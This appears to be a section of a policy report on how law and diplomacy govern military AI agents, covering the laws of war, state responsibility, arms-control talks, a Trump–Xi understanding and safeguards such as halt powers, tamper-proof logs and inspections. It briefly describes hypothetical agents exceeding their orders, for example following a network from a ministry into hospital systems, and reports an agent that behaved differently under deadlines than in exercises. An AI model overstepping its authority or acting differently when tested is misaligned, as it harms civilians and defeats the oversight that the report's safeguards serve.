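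### What the law of armed conflict requires

The law of armed conflict binds every party to a war, whatever tools it uses. People who plan an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. They may not attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage, and they must call off an attack if they learn the target is protected.

These duties belong to people, so an analysis agent affects them only indirectly. A commander may use the agent's assessment as evidence but remains responsible for checking it where that is feasible. Agents could also make the duty more demanding, because a force whose software can check every target against recent satellite images will find it harder to argue that checking a school's surroundings was not feasible.

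The law of armed conflict has two gaps for cyber agents. First, lawyers disagree about which cyber operations count as attacks, although armed forces must take constant care to spare civilians in all military operations. Second, the law does not apply in peacetime, when most spying happens. States still may not use force against or coerce one another in peacetime, but international law has no general ban on espionage.

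Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty, also requires its members to check whether a new weapon would be lawful. The United States has not joined but reviews its weapons under its own policies. These reviews work best for weapons that stay the same, but Hegseth wants new models in use within 30 days of release. Lawyers who approve an agent one month could be responsible for a system that behaves differently the next.

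### When an agent goes beyond its orders

In 2001 the UN's International Law Commission set out the rules on state responsibility in articles that courts widely rely on. Under these rules, a state answers for the conduct of its soldiers and officials even when they exceed their authority or disobey instructions. If the agent that mapped the energy ministry's network shut down four hospitals' records, its government would therefore have a poor defence in saying that nobody ordered it.

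The articles were written for people, and no international court appears to have applied them to an AI agent. The easiest way to apply them is to treat the agent as a tool. An official launched it, so its actions are the state's conduct, just as a missile strike would be even if the missile missed its target. Treating the agent as a kind of official would lead to the same result, because the state would be responsible even if the agent exceeded its instructions.

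State responsibility is harder to determine for private companies. If the law empowers a company to exercise government authority, the state is responsible for what the company does in that capacity, even when the company exceeds its authority. If a company only acts on a state's instructions or under its control, the state may not be responsible for acts that go beyond those instructions. Companies that hack criminals under Trump's August memorandum probably belong in the first group, since the government approves each operation and they act on its behalf.

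A state is responsible for an agent's act only if the act is attributable to the state and breaks one of its legal obligations. A state breaks some obligations only if it was careless or acted intentionally, and a government might argue that it took every reasonable precaution with its agent. A victim would need the agent's records to rebut that argument.

The same rules limit what a defender's agent may do. In the hypothetical crisis between A and B, B's agent disabled computers in a third country. The law allows a state to respond to a wrong with countermeasures that would otherwise be illegal, but only against the state responsible. Unless the third country was responsible, B would need another justification and might have to pay for the damage.

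Payment can come too late to prevent escalation. In 1996, eight years after the USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, the United States agreed to pay the victims' families $61.8 million without admitting legal liability. A state can also be responsible even if no person is guilty of a crime. War crimes generally require intent or knowledge, so a commander who had no reason to expect an AI agent's actions would probably not have committed one.

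### The talks on autonomous weapons

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) restricts particular weapons through separate protocols. Its 128 parties have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years. In November 2026 they met in Geneva to decide whether to negotiate a binding protocol on these weapons by 2028. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the campaign for a binding protocol. Jurist reports that the coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to one.

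Russia raised procedural objections and argued that the laws of war already govern autonomous weapons. It also cited an earlier paper in which it argued that the talks must balance humanitarian concerns with states' defence interests. The United States preferred voluntary norms to treaty prohibitions. Russia is right that existing law applies, but a general duty to take feasible precautions doesn't specify how long a commander may let a weapon run unsupervised or whether anyone must be able to stop it.

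The CCW works by consensus, so one state can block a decision. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how states cut back the text on the last night. The majority first accepted an "instrument" with binding and non-binding elements instead of a "protocol". At about 2:00 a.m., the proposal was to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions", and by 3:30 both had been removed. Løvold supports a treaty and blames both countries, but he does not report an American objection to any specific wording that night.

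The parties finally agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". A group of government experts will draft it in 2027 and 2028, and states will decide only afterwards whether it should be binding. Switzerland, whose ambassador presided, called this a "significant step forward", while the ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules. The wording goes a little further than the experts' previous mandate, which covered only "elements of an instrument". But Russia, the United States or any other party can still prevent the instrument from becoming law.

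Supporters could negotiate a treaty elsewhere, as states did to ban landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. The United States, Russia and China have joined neither treaty and would probably stay out of this one too. Even a strong treaty might not cover agents that hack networks or draft target lists, because the talks concern weapons that select and engage targets without human intervention. An agent that drafts a target list leaves the attack to someone else.

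### Summits and UN resolutions

The summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which the Netherlands and South Korea started in 2023, cover military AI in general, not only weapons. Support for their documents has fallen even though they are voluntary. In Seoul in 2024, 61 states endorsed a "Blueprint for Action", but China did not. At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 participating states signed the declaration. The United States and China declined.

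UN General Assembly resolutions attract much larger majorities but do not bind states either. In December 2024 the assembly voted 166 to 3 for a resolution on autonomous weapons that set up further consultations in New York. The same month, it voted 159 to 2 for a broader resolution on military AI that asked the secretary-general to collect states' views. Russia voted against both. The votes show that most governments want some kind of rules, but not whether they agree on what those rules should require of an agent.

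### What Trump and Xi agreed

On November 20, 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Trump and President Xi Jinping of China had agreed on human involvement in military AI at their meeting in Shenzhen. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him describing the agreement in three ways, using "SI", for "super intelligence", to mean AI:

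- "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes"
- AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions"
- "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved"

These commitments differ. The first could cover an agent's choice of which computer to enter next. The third covers only the start of a large operation, so an officer could launch one, let agents run it and still comply. "Involved" is also weaker than "approve". Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the understanding will work.

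The agreement did not appear in any written statement released after the talks, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026). Catherine Thorbecke (2026) reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* that China's account did include the principle that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". So neither government has committed in writing to a definition of a "major" operation, a list of systems or a way of checking compliance. The two presidents will have another chance to do so in mid-December, when they are due to meet at the G20 summit in Miami.

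### Earlier promises on nuclear weapons

In November 2024 Xi and President Joe Biden had already made a narrower commitment, affirming the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their written accounts of the meeting.

The United States, Britain and France had made a broader promise in 2022, to keep humans in control of all actions critical to "informing and executing" a decision on nuclear use. "Informing" matters in a case like the crisis between A and B, where B's officers read in an AI summary that they were probably under nuclear attack. A leader who acted on that summary would still be making the decision, as Xi and Biden required, but the broader promise would also require human control over critical parts of the warning.

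American policy has since become less clear. Trump's June order rescinded a 2024 memorandum by Biden "and associated guidance". That guidance had prohibited agencies from using AI to remove the human in the loop from actions critical to a president's decisions about using nuclear weapons. The order's public text contains no such prohibition, although its classified annex may. A law Congress passed in December 2024 still makes it American policy to require human action in carrying out a president's decisions about using nuclear weapons.

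### How far each rule reaches

| Rule | Whom it binds | Cyber agent | Analysis agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 (2023) | The Pentagon | Excluded | Covered only as part of a weapon |
| Trump's June 2026 order | US armed forces and intelligence agencies | Covered in general terms | Covered in general terms |
| British AI directive | Ministry of Defence | Covered, but not for the intelligence agencies | Covered |
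| Law of armed conflict | All parties to a war | Covered in wartime, with a dispute over what counts as an attack | Covered through the people who rely on it |
| State responsibility | All states | Covered if the act breaks an obligation | Covered if it leads to an unlawful act |
| Planned CCW instrument | Nobody yet | Probably outside | Probably outside |
| REAIM and UN resolutions on military AI | Nobody | Covered in principle | Covered in principle |
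| Trump–Xi understanding | Nobody legally | Depends on what "major" means | Unclear |

### Safeguards and the failures they address

More specific safeguards could fill some of these gaps. Directive 3000.09 already requires several such safeguards for weapons, and the Pentagon could extend them to cyber agents by removing the directive's cyber exclusion or writing a parallel directive.

| Safeguard | Failure it addresses | Main weakness |
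|---|---|---|
| Realistic testing, including deadlines | An agent holds back in exercises but not under time pressure, as GPT-5.2 did in Payne's games | The next version of the model may behave differently |
| Authorisation by a named person | Only the last reviewer gets the blame, or nobody does | A name means little if that person saw only a summary |
| A list of permitted targets, enforced outside the agent | An agent follows a connection from a ministry to a hospital | Planners may not know what else a listed system does |
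| Tamper-proof logs | Investigators can't reconstruct an error, or a leader can't show that it was unintended | A log can be genuine but incomplete |
| The power to halt an agent | Errors multiply or spread to other agents | It fails if the agent is out of contact |
| Incident reporting | A warning doesn't reach the people who could act on it, as happened at OpenAI | Secret units have reasons not to report |
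| Hotlines between states | A rival mistakes an accident for an attack | The rival has to answer and believe the caller |

Tamper-proof logs usually depend on a hash, a short code computed from a piece of data that changes completely if anyone alters the data. Each entry's hash also includes the previous one:

*hashₙ = H(entryₙ, hashₙ₋₁)*

If someone rewrites an entry, every later hash changes. A government could deposit the latest hash with a neutral state every hour. The hash would reveal nothing about the operation. After an accident, the government could release the log and prove that it had not rewritten the entries since depositing their hashes. It could not prove that the agent had recorded everything, or that there was no second agent with different orders.

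This safeguard conflicts with the Army's plans for ECHOTRIBBLE. Agents that delete themselves would leave few records, and a halt command might not reach them. The Army could instead give each agent an expiry time, when the agent would stop unless it had received new permission. A short expiry would limit the damage from an error but could end a useful operation if the connection failed.

Incident reporting would be most useful for near misses, which are more common than disasters. American pilots can report their own mistakes confidentially to a system run by NASA, and armed forces could create a classified equivalent for incidents involving AI agents. It would have to protect an officer who reports that an agent entered the wrong network, since that officer may also have approved the operation.

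States have used hotlines since the United States and the Soviet Union set one up in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. In September 2026 the US announced a channel with China for AI incidents, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Either side can still refuse to talk, as China's defence minister did in February 2023 when he declined a call from his American counterpart after American forces shot down a Chinese balloon.

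### Why compliance is hard to verify

Suppose states A and B agree that a person must approve every entry into a new network, and B sends inspectors to A. The inspectors could examine the agent's code and watch it request approval. But A could have copies that enter networks without approval, on computers the inspectors don't know about. Copying software takes minutes and leaves little that a satellite could see.

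Inspectors would also have to test the model, because inspecting its code doesn't reveal everything it will do. Finding a rare breach could take tens of thousands of runs, which would have to resemble real operations. A would be reluctant to show B what those operations look like, and would also fear that B's inspectors might find weaknesses in the agent and use them.

Some chips can produce a signed statement of which software they are running. Under an agreement between two countries, inspectors could use this to confirm that a declared computer was running an approved agent without seeing the agent's code. It would not reveal undeclared computers, and both countries would have to trust the chip's manufacturer, which is difficult if it is based in one of them.

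Rules about targets are easier to check than rules about human approval. If two states promised to stay out of each other's nuclear command networks, each could look for intruders in its own systems without inspecting the other's AI agents. Any intrusion would break the promise, whether or not an officer had approved it. The targeted state would still have to detect the intruder and establish that the other state had sent it.
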